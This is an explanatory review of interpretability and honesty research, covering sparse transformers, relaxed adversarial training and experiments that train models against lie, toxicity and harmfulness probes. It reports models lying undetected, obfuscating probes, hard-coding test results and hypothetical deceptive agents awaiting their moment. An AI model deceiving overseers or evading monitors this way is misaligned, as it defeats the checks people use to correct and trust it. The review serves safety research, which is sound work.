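The most detailed test of sparse weights is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to zero. Neurons in ordinary language models usually respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A network with few connections is less able to spread concepts this way.

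After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one weight in 1,000 left. They also limited how many activations could be nonzero, typically to a quarter of the values at each point. When they penalised a smooth approximation instead of enforcing a limit, the models predicted text slightly worse at every level of sparsity.

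The researchers then looked for circuits, meaning the parts of a model that carry out particular tasks:

1. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string.
2. They attached a switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one of the numbers that the layers share.
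3. A node that is switched off no longer responds to the input. Its activation stays at its average over the training data.
4. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the switches to perform the task with as few active nodes as possible.
5. They kept the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, and counted its connections.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit can perform the task on its own, and the model fails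 at the task if the circuit is removed.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text and checking whether the average is high enough. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting the mistake correctly is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit, because the researchers hadn't used this behaviour to find the circuit.

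These were favourable cases, though. The researchers picked three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. The nodes in the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, but the main nodes in the bracket circuit have 283, and components the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

Making a network readable also makes it less capable. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Adding width while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, partly because of hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion using the parts of the chip that handle irregular patterns. Gao and colleagues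 conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a problem in their survey of November 2026.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. The researchers suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to learn which circuits to look for in stronger ones. They also suggest training a sparse model alongside a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply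 the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

### Do small circuits describe the model?

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an independent replication, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. It also tested whether the circuits describe what the full model does. In one test, the author searched for a circuit that completes sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule the model had no reason to learn. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for a circuit that correctly chooses "he" or "she".

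Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The author searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these, a circuit can get the pronoun right either by matching it to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. But many of the circuits were nearly always wrong on those sentences.

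The author blames the method for extracting circuits, not sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI had held them at their average. The author chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. Circuit size is a poor target by itself, because searching hard for small circuits can produce convincing but false explanations.

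In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without first choosing a task. They remove one weight at a time, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. The rule passes if the first restoration undoes at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing the weight, and the second undoes at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

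By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in one of OpenAI's sparse models have such a rule. In another pair of models with the same architecture, the figures are 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore helps considerably, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the algorithm.

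Limiting active neurons instead of weights may be a more efficient way to make networks readable. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only eight can be active at each token. A language model described what activates each of 100 neurons, then used its descriptions to guess which new examples would activate them. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing. The paper also searched for the circuits behind 15 individual predictions. Of these predictions, 14 needed at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

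Across 35 models, they fitted the loss with

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the relative width of the layers and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. But the dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the full price of the limit was eight times the width. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for models that do more than write simple stories.

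### Penalising what a model would do

If developers could read a network's mechanisms, they could penalise behaviour during training that no test can produce. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked through this idea in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, building on a proposal by Christiano. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and the developer penalises the model for that behaviour. Unacceptable behaviour includes deception but not honest mistakes.

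Good behaviour during training is limited evidence even without any deception. Suppose that a model has behaved acceptably on n inputs, that it will meet m more of the same kind, and that every failure rate was equally plausible at the start. The chance of at least one unacceptable act is then

m / (n + m + 1)

After a million acceptable answers, the chance of at least one unacceptable answer is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs and 50% over the next million. The calculation doesn't apply if the model can distinguish training from real use.

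Hubinger gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can easily check whether two numbers are the factors by multiplying them, but no adversary can find the factors to construct an input that triggers the misbehavior. Somebody may eventually publish the factors, and the model would then misbehave on inputs that contain them.

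In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a situation, for instance "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, who could be a person working with a trusted earlier version of the model, examines the model's internals and estimates how it would behave. The adversary looks for the description that maximises the penalty:

penalty = P(the situation occurs) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, if it occurs)

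Suppose the situation has a 1% chance of occurring. If the overseer can't understand the model and estimates a 20% chance that it would behave unacceptably there, the penalty is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. If the overseer can see that nothing in the model checks for the factors, and lowers the estimate to 0.1%, the penalty falls to 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. An overseer who stays uncertain by default therefore puts pressure on the model to be readable as well as to behave well.

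Hubinger thinks the hardest requirement is that there is a capable model whose good behaviour an overseer can verify, and that training can find it. He lists three ways to make models transparent enough: better tools for inspecting finished models, training that rewards transparency, and architectures that are easier to read. ARC is working on a related plan that would replace the overseer's judgement with a mathematical estimate of the probability of catastrophic failure, calculated from the network's weights. Training would then lower this estimate, without needing an example of the failure.

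### Tools that stay accurate under training

An overseer's penalty also rewards a model for looking acceptable to the overseer's tools. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger treats withstanding this pressure as a separate goal and ranks it among eight levels of transparency. Higher numbers in the table mean greater expected difficulty.

| What the tools must cover | Explain a finished model | Explain how training produced it | Stay accurate when developers train on them |
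|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the important parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Any property, anywhere in a model that isn't trying to evade them | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Any property, anywhere in a model that is trying to evade them | 7 | 7 | 8 |

If a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer trains the model until the tool no longer shows this, the training could have obfuscated the goal rather than removed it. A tool that stays accurate under training would rule this out. Hubinger wrote in 2022 that progress on such tools was "essentially nonexistent".

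He distinguishes this from training a model to be transparent, which only ensures that the tools work. Weight sparsity is an example of training for transparency, and it creates no particular incentive for a model to hide a lie. A developer would create one by finding a circuit in the sparse network that predicts the reviewer's verdict and penalising the model for having it. Training might then remove the circuit or only hide it from the search. None of the experiments with sparse networks described above tested which would happen.

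Measures of simplicity can fail in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues point out that an earlier method for making neurons less active could hide their additional meanings without removing them. Hubinger suggests testing this directly by training a small model until a standard measure classifies every attention head as one that copies earlier text, then checking whether the heads do anything else.

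He thinks the best protection is to understand each change as training makes it, because developers could then see whether the change made the model more readable or exploited a flaw in the measure. He thinks solving alignment would be "solidly within reach" once tools reach level 6. These tools fail once a model is actively deceptive, so developers would use them earlier to train away something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. This works only if deception really can't arise without what was trained away.

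### The cost of understanding

In the discussion under Filan's later essay, a critic doubts that full mechanistic understanding is affordable. Laptops are designed to be understandable, yet the critic would be shocked if anyone understood how one loads a website down to the individual logic gates. Neural networks aren't designed to be understandable, and advanced ones could be at least as complex as a laptop. The critic also expects the effort needed to understand a model to grow faster than the model's size, because people may not recognise modules even where they exist. Even if effort grew only in proportion to size, a readable system might cost 100 times as much as an unreadable one.

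Filan cited several reasons to expect little loss from making networks readable, including research that trains networks so that small decision trees can represent them. The critic replies that this training method works only on simple tasks. On the task most typical of neural networks, recognising certain speech sounds, the network could tell a positive example from a negative one about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for the tree and 50% for guessing.

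Filan agrees that the goal is difficult, but argues that nobody knows how difficult because few people have tried. He says that only the developers need to understand the system, and he expects planning to involve cleaner algorithms than image recognition does. If so, the parts of a model that matter most for safety may be easier to read than the image classifiers behind the critic's estimate. Gao and colleagues are less sure, and say that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

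The critic's estimate also assumed that people would do most of the work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write and test their explanations without anyone inspecting the individual weights, so human effort is now a much smaller obstacle. But this conflicts with another of Filan's conditions, that trusted algorithms produce and interpret the explanations. He would allow a machine-learning system to do this only after people had made it transparent and checked it.

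## Does training on a detector make a model honest?

Critics worry most about training a model against what a detector finds inside it, which the experiments on sparse networks did not do. Other researchers have trained ordinary language models this way, using detectors of lies, flattery, toxic language and harmful advice. Some of their models became more honest, while others kept lying in ways the detector missed. Much of the difference came from which model's activations the detector read, whether gradients passed through it, and whether the researchers retrained it as the model changed.

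### When lying pays

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector only to help label the training data. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the assistant's instructions include a log of the incident. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts information the assistant was given.

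The experiment uses fixed rules to simulate two kinds of labellers at a company. Cheap labellers prefer the deceptive answer unless something alerts them to the lie, while expensive labellers always recognise and reject lies. The detector is a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the examples. An expensive labeller reviews any answer the detector flags. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, the truth gets 1, and a detected lie gets −1.

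If the detector catches a lie with probability p, the lie earns on average

2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p

The model always gets a reward of 1 for telling the truth, so honesty gets more reward on average than lying if the detector catches more than one third of lies. If it catches 80% of them, the average reward for a lie is −0.4.

This assumes that every lie is equally easy to detect. Suppose instead that the detector catches 90% of one kind of lie and 10% of another. The first kind earns −0.7 on average and the second earns 1.7. A model that tells both kinds equally often earns 0.5 on average, which is less than an honest model earns, but a model that has learned to tell only the second kind earns more than an honest one. Honesty earns the most only if the detector catches more than a third of every kind of lie the model can learn to tell.

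The detector wasn't needed to reach the break-even point in this experiment, because half of the answers were lies. At a detection rate of 80%, with 1% of truthful answers wrongly flagged, the method uses 54,600 expensive labels, including those needed to train the detector, for 120,000 answers. Using the same number of labels for random checks would catch about 45% of lies, which by the formula above is enough for honesty to earn more reward than lying. A detector is more useful when lies are rare. If 5% of answers were lies, the same detector would flag about 5% of all answers and still catch 80% of the lies. Random checks on that many answers would catch only 5% of the lies, and lying would still earn an average reward of 1.85. Cundy and Gleave expect companies to adopt something similar because of the savings, even though it still rewards undetected lies.

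### Models that search for lies and models that don't

The researchers trained models on these labels with two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the other. It is off-policy, meaning the model learns only from answers already in the dataset. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it writes itself. The model writes eight answers to each question, a reward model fitted to the labels scores them, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely. This lets the model try out lies that aren't in the dataset.

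With both algorithms, the researchers used the detector only to label the dataset's answers, based on the original Llama's activations on those answers. They did not retrain the detector or pass gradients through it. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and agreed with human judgements 91% of the time.

GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. In one run, the detector caught 57% of lies and the model lied 93% of the time, with almost all of its lies scoring below the detector's threshold. In another, the detector caught 95% and the model lied 8% of the time. DPO was much less sensitive to the detection rate. Its models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic rates, and one lied 15% of the time after training with a detector that caught 82% of lies.

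GRPO therefore needed a detection rate about twice the break-even point of one third, as one would expect if training found lies that were harder to detect than average. DPO seems to have learned how often the labels favoured lies without learning which lies the detector misses. By Cundy and Gleave's figures, a model that copied the labels' overall preference would have lied about 17% of the time at a detection rate of 82%, close to the 15% they observed.

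The low rates mean that the model stayed honest despite a reward for undetected lies, not that either algorithm made a dishonest model honest. The original Llama lied in 22% of its answers, often because the instructions said that outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. Before applying either algorithm, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, after which it seldom lied.

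The result also depended on the KL penalty, which kept the model close to this mostly honest starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO models trained with a weak penalty gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, and the rate fell towards zero as the penalty increased. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and it had no clear effect on models trained with DPO. A strong penalty can help keep a model honest only when the reference model is already honest, because it preserves the reference model's behaviour either way.

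Accurate detectors may also have worked partly because the reward model couldn't learn which lies escape them. The dataset contains about 60,000 lies, so a detector that catches 70% leaves 18,000 undetected, while one that catches 95% leaves 3,000. One version of the reward model, trained on the exact rewards instead of the labellers' choices, recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, but only 35% when it caught 88%. With this version, models trained with GRPO remained deceptive up to higher detection rates. A more capable reward model might need even fewer examples, so a detector that keeps a small model honest may not be accurate enough for a large one. Tests on models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

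A developer could still have caught many of the lies from the model trained against the 57% detector by lowering the detection threshold. Those lies scored under the threshold but far higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would also have caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave also tried a variant that penalises every flagged answer without review. Most of the resulting models were honest at detection rates between 80% and 90%, but lying increased again above 90%. A detector that catches nearly every lie also flags many truthful answers, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that these false alarms helped the reward model learn what the detector responds to. The result is preliminary, and a single run accounts for much of the increase in lying.

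### Cheating on programming tasks

Cundy and Gleave rewarded undetected lies directly. In practice, a model is more likely to deceive because a dishonest shortcut gets a good grade. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, studied that situation in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that a model could pass by hard-coding the expected test results. They subtracted a deception probe's reading from the reward.

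The outcomes differ in whether the model deceives and, if so, why the probe misses it. Some models stay honest. Others have an "obfuscated policy", meaning they write deceptive text that doesn't trigger the probe. In models with "obfuscated activations", the text is still deceptive, but the internal representations have changed, so the probe no longer recognises the deception. Honest models emerged when both the probe penalty and the KL penalty were high enough.

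Critics of training on internal readings would expect the probe penalty to cause the changes in the activations. The researchers found that the activations drifted away from what the probe could read whether or not the reward included the probe. The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. The gradient explains why. If the model writes a text with probability π and receives a reward R that depends on its own activations, then

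gradient of average reward = average of [R × gradient of log π(text)] + average of [gradient of R with the text held fixed]

The last term describes how the reward would change if training altered the activations but not the words. Policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO leave it out, so they don't push a model to change only its activations, even when that would increase the reward.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a probe less effective. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models trained on harmless data with no probe involved, which sometimes made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. When it did, a probe trained before the fine-tuning kept only 38% of its ability to separate harmful from ordinary requests at the last position before the model's answer. A newly trained probe kept 67%. At the request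 itself, both probes worked about as well as before. If a probe stops working after training, a developer therefore needs to compare the model with one trained without the probe before concluding that it learned to evade the probe.

### Sycophancy and toxicity

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, made an early attempt to use a probe of internal activations to penalise sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked a model for feedback on poems and told it that the user liked or disliked them. A model that isn't sycophantic should be equally positive either way. The probe measured sycophancy from the activations of a separate reward model as it graded each answer, and they subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the ordinary reward.

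They then had a language model write up to 32 answers and picked the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the selected feedback became more sycophantic under the ordinary reward and less sycophantic under the new one. They never trained the model that wrote the answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would teach it to evade the probe. Choosing among 32 answers is also a much weaker test of a probe than thousands of training updates.

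*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, by Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz, compares two uses of a fixed probe on a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training. In one, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe on its original activations picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. No gradients passed through the probe. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, or to 15% when ten probes chose together. When a classifier that read only the text chose instead, the share fell to 11%. This is unsurprising because toxicity is visible in the text, so reading the activations can add little information.

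In the other use, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and put the probe in the loss, so gradients passed through the probe into the model's activations. Fine-tuning alone raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the probe raised it to 35%. The difference is three replies on 100 test comments, which could easily be chance. Multiplying the penalty by up to 1,000 didn't reliably improve the result.

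Wehner and Fritz also measured how well probes worked after training, using AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad example above a random good one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Newly trained probes scored 0.77 after DPO with the text classifier, 0.93 after DPO with one probe, and 0.99 after DPO with ten probes, so the run that used no probe damaged probes the most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices may preserve the distinction the probe relies on, because the model needs that distinction to predict which reply the probe will pick. But they ran each version only once and call the results noisy. They also can't tell whether training removed toxic content from the model's internal computation or only from its output.

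### Probes that follow the model

The clearest comparison of fixed and retrained probes is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen. They started with two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B, whose developers never trained it to refuse, and the other was Llama 3 8B, from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. They then trained each model for 50 steps. In each step, the model answered a few harmful and harmless requests, and a probe read the model's own activations at layer 19. With z as the probe's raw score, which is positive for harmful text, each token added

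max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss. A token with a score of 0.5 costs 1.5, and one with a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. Gradients passed through the probe. A KL penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones. The training included no examples of how to answer a harmful request well, so everything the model learned about harm came from the probe.

The researchers tried this with three kinds of probe. A frozen probe stayed fixed throughout. An updated probe was trained further after every step, using the same labelled examples but the changed model's activations. A reinitialised probe was trained again from scratch after every step. They also compared a single linear probe with a group of 16 non-linear ones. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much useful help the models gave with 40 harmful requests not used in training.

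| Probe during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Reinitialised | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero while the models remained harmful. This obfuscation occurred in both models and with every type of probe the researchers tried. Updated and reinitialised probes brought the scores down to about 0.09, the score of the standard Llama 3 8B, which refuses harmful requests. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports the same pattern, but it appears to be an earlier version of this work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

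Answers with low scores weren't necessarily good, because the probe penalised harmful representations without indicating what the models should write instead. The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, a trained Llama gave a recipe for "bomb" chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text, especially from Mistral.

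The models did resist a common attack, in which someone writes the start of a cooperative answer and lets the model continue. Under this attack, the standard Llama scored 0.59, while the one trained with 16 updated probes scored 0.07. This suggests that training changed more than the first few words of each answer, although nobody designed an attack against these models in particular.

The same researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, against lie probes on 16 of its layers. They had trained the probes on examples in which a model had been told to lie. They tested the model on MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then measures whether it contradicts them under pressure. Before training, the model avoided contradicting itself on 47% of the prompts. Training with updated probes raised this to 63% using one linear probe per layer, 70% using groups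 of non-linear probes, and 75% using groups of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained model objected that fossils show it did exist.

This is good evidence that gradients through a lie detector can improve honesty in situations unlike the training examples. The size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers saved the model after each of up to 30 steps and chose the version that scored as most honest on the same 100 MASK prompts used for the final figures, so those figures are probably somewhat too high. An evasive answer counts as honest on this measure if it doesn't contradict the model's stated belief. The reported lie-detector runs all used updated probes, so they don't show whether a frozen probe would have failed, as one did for harmfulness.

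### The dispute over retraining

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda expected that regularly retraining a probe would make the technique more effective but would also leave models that are hard to probe at all. The harmfulness experiments strongly support the first prediction, but they showed little sign that models had become hard to probe. After training, the researchers fitted a new linear probe to each model and measured its AUROC on held-out answers.

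| Probe during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Updated | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reinitialised | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Retraining the probe lowered the score by at most 0.01 compared with leaving it frozen. In the lie-detector runs, new probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. The only hint of Nanda's effect was that some later layers became harder to read when the researchers reinitialised the probe at every step.

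These runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a longer one, in which Mistral received 400 updates with gradients passing through a probe. Afterwards the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. New linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87. The penalty applied only at layer 19, but the original probes on other layers also became less accurate, from about the sixth layer onwards. So if a developer trains on one probe and holds back others from different layers of the same model, the held-out probes may also stop working, and the developer would then have to train new ones.

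The same work also tested a reward computed from a frozen copy of the model, similar to Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations. The original probe stayed accurate, but the trained models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained with the probe in the loss.

The evidence so far goes against Nanda's worry, but the main tests of the new probes used answers from existing datasets, which the trained model hadn't written. A model might represent that someone else's answer is a lie and still show nothing readable when it lies itself. So the tests show that the concept remains readable, which was Nanda's specific concern, but not that a new probe would catch the trained model's remaining lies. A probe's score can also depend more on the topic than on the model's conduct. When a trained Llama wrote a harmless dessert recipe, a new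 probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

Training a new probe also requires labelled examples, which are easy to collect for toxic comments or requests for weapons but much harder to collect for a capable model's lies. The most important lies to include are those nobody has noticed, so nobody can label them.

### Why the results differ

The table brings the experiments together. In every row where the detector wasn't retrained, it stayed as it was before training began.

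| Use of the detector | Activations read | Gradients through it? | Retrained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score, best of 32 answers | A separate reward model's | No | No | Less sycophancy |
| Lie detector for labels, DPO | The original model's | No | No | Under 25% lies at realistic detection rates |
| Lie detector for labels, GRPO | The original model's | No | No | From 8% to over 90% lies |
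| Deception probe in the reward, programming tasks | The trained model's | No | No | Honest if probe and KL penalties are high enough |
| Toxicity probe for labels, DPO | The original model's | No | No | Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% |
| Toxicity probe in the loss | The trained model's | Yes | No | 35% toxic replies, against 38% without it |
| Harmfulness probe in the loss | The trained model's | Yes | No | Still mostly harmful |
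| Harmfulness probe in the loss | The trained model's | Yes | Yes | Mostly harmless, often incoherent |
| Lie probes in the loss | The trained model's | Yes | Yes | Honest on 63% to 75% of prompts, up from 47% |

When gradients pass through a frozen probe, a model can become obfuscated without any incentive to misbehave. The harmfulness experiments didn't reward harmful answers, but the models kept giving them because lowering the probe's score took less change than learning to behave differently. Updating the probe removes that option, because the score rises again once the probe has adapted to the model. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* predicted that gradients through a probe would fail, and this was right for frozen probes, but the results with updated probes show that gradients are only part of the problem.

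When the detector affects only labels or rewards, obfuscation depends more on whether undetected misconduct is rewarded and whether the model can find it. Undetected lies were rewarded equally under DPO and GRPO, but only GRPO let the model try new answers and learn which ones scored well. This complicates the same essay's argument that rewards are the safer option. The essay assumes that the detector is accurate at the start and misses few cases. GRPO produced a mostly honest model when the detector caught 95% of lies, which fits that assumption, but a model that nearly always lied when the detector caught 57%.

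The model's behavior before training also matters. Cundy and Gleave started with a mostly honest model and tested whether it would stay honest. A strong KL penalty helped because it kept the model close to its original behavior. The harmfulness experiments started with models that complied with harmful requests, and their KL penalty applied only to ordinary requests, so the penalty couldn't have caused the improvement. These experiments are a better test of whether training on a detector can produce new behavior, though harmfulness is easier to label than dishonesty.

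Two student projects from Stanford offer weaker evidence that a detector can be accurate and still make a poor training target. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a linear probe could predict whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. When they used the probe to choose among 16 answers, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. When they used it as the reward, accuracy fell by 22 points in one run and 25 in another. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check prevented the collapse, because wrong answers then received almost no reward, however high their probe scores. This fix requires an exact check of every answer, which isn't available for most lies that a developer would need a detector to catch.

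In the other project, *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro added an internal reading of sycophancy to the reward. The reading fell by more than one standard deviation, but behaviour, as judged by a language model from the answers, did not change significantly. Carneiro stresses that the experiment covered one model, one trait and one way of weighting the reward, and doesn't conclude that probe rewards are a bad idea in general.

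The harmfulness experiments support the same conclusion. Before training, one linear probe and a group of 16 non-linear ones were about equally good at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. When used as updated training signals, they led to final scores of 0.22 and 0.05 respectively on Llama. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training target. To find out, developers have to train on the detector and check the model's behaviour separately.

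## Does dishonesty take more computation?

A penalty on computation can favour honesty only if lying takes more computation than telling the truth. It seems natural that it would, because once they have worked out the truth, an honest speaker can just report it, while a liar has to invent something else, predict what the listener will believe and keep the story consistent. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, an innocent murder suspect can remember what they did on the night of the murder, but the murderer has to make up the details and avoid contradicting them later.

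Let T be the work of finding the truth, S the work of inventing a false story, and B the work of predicting what the listener will believe. Leaving out the work of stating the answer, which everyone has to do, this gives

honest answer = T

considered lie = T + S + B

A considered lie, where the liar works out the truth first, always takes more computation than an honest answer. But a liar who doesn't care what the truth is can skip that step, and then lying takes less computation whenever inventing the lie and predicting the listener's reaction together take less than finding the truth. Suppose that checking a program for faults takes 8 units of computation, inventing a plausible report takes 2, and predicting the reviewer's reaction takes 3. The honest report takes 8 units, the considered lie 13, and a report invented without checking only 5. A stock answer such as "no faults found" might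 take almost none.

The comparison also depends on what the model has already computed. In the SmartVault example, T is only the work of looking up what the predictor has already computed. A penalty is much more likely to work against lies about something the model already knows than against false claims to have done work it skipped.

### Agents that wait for their moment

Much of the theoretical debate is about models that only pretend to share their trainers' goals. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano describes a "daemon", an agent that makes good predictions because it has realised that only good predictors survive training. Once conditions change, it may use its predictions to pursue its own goals. He asks whether minimal circuits, which solve a problem with as few logic gates as possible, are free of daemons.

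There is a simple reason to think they might be. A daemon has to keep checking whether it is still in training, and a model that really has the intended goals doesn't. If nothing else differs, the smallest circuit should leave out the check. Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that this can fail when the most efficient way to handle many tasks is to learn each one as it comes up:

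1. Take a large set of tasks, such as classifying images according to a new set of labelled examples each time.
2. Suppose the smallest circuit that does well enough on average doesn't store the solutions. It searches for a model that fits the examples and then runs that model.
3. Suppose that on one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.
4. Combine all the tasks into one, whose starting state determines which of the original tasks comes up. Average performance means the same as before, so the smallest circuit is also the same, and it is deceptive from some starting states.

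The wasteful check reappears because the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest model. One commenter points out that the proof would work equally well if deception were replaced with any other property, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit performs a search. The argument therefore depends on whether the situation in the second and third steps ever arises.

Another commenter doubts that it does. People use machine learning because they can't write down a direct solution, but a direct solution would be faster, and in the extreme case it could be a table of stored answers. Hubinger replies that the table grows with the number of tasks while the learning algorithm doesn't. If each stored solution takes 1,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes a million, the table is smaller only below 1,000 tasks. The commenter agrees that a table would eventually be less efficient,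 but expects the most efficient solution to be a collection of good heuristics that does no search. A penalty on computation might also affect the model that the search finds, since running that model counts towards the total. Hubinger concluded that penalising computation might be part of the solution but can't be all of it.

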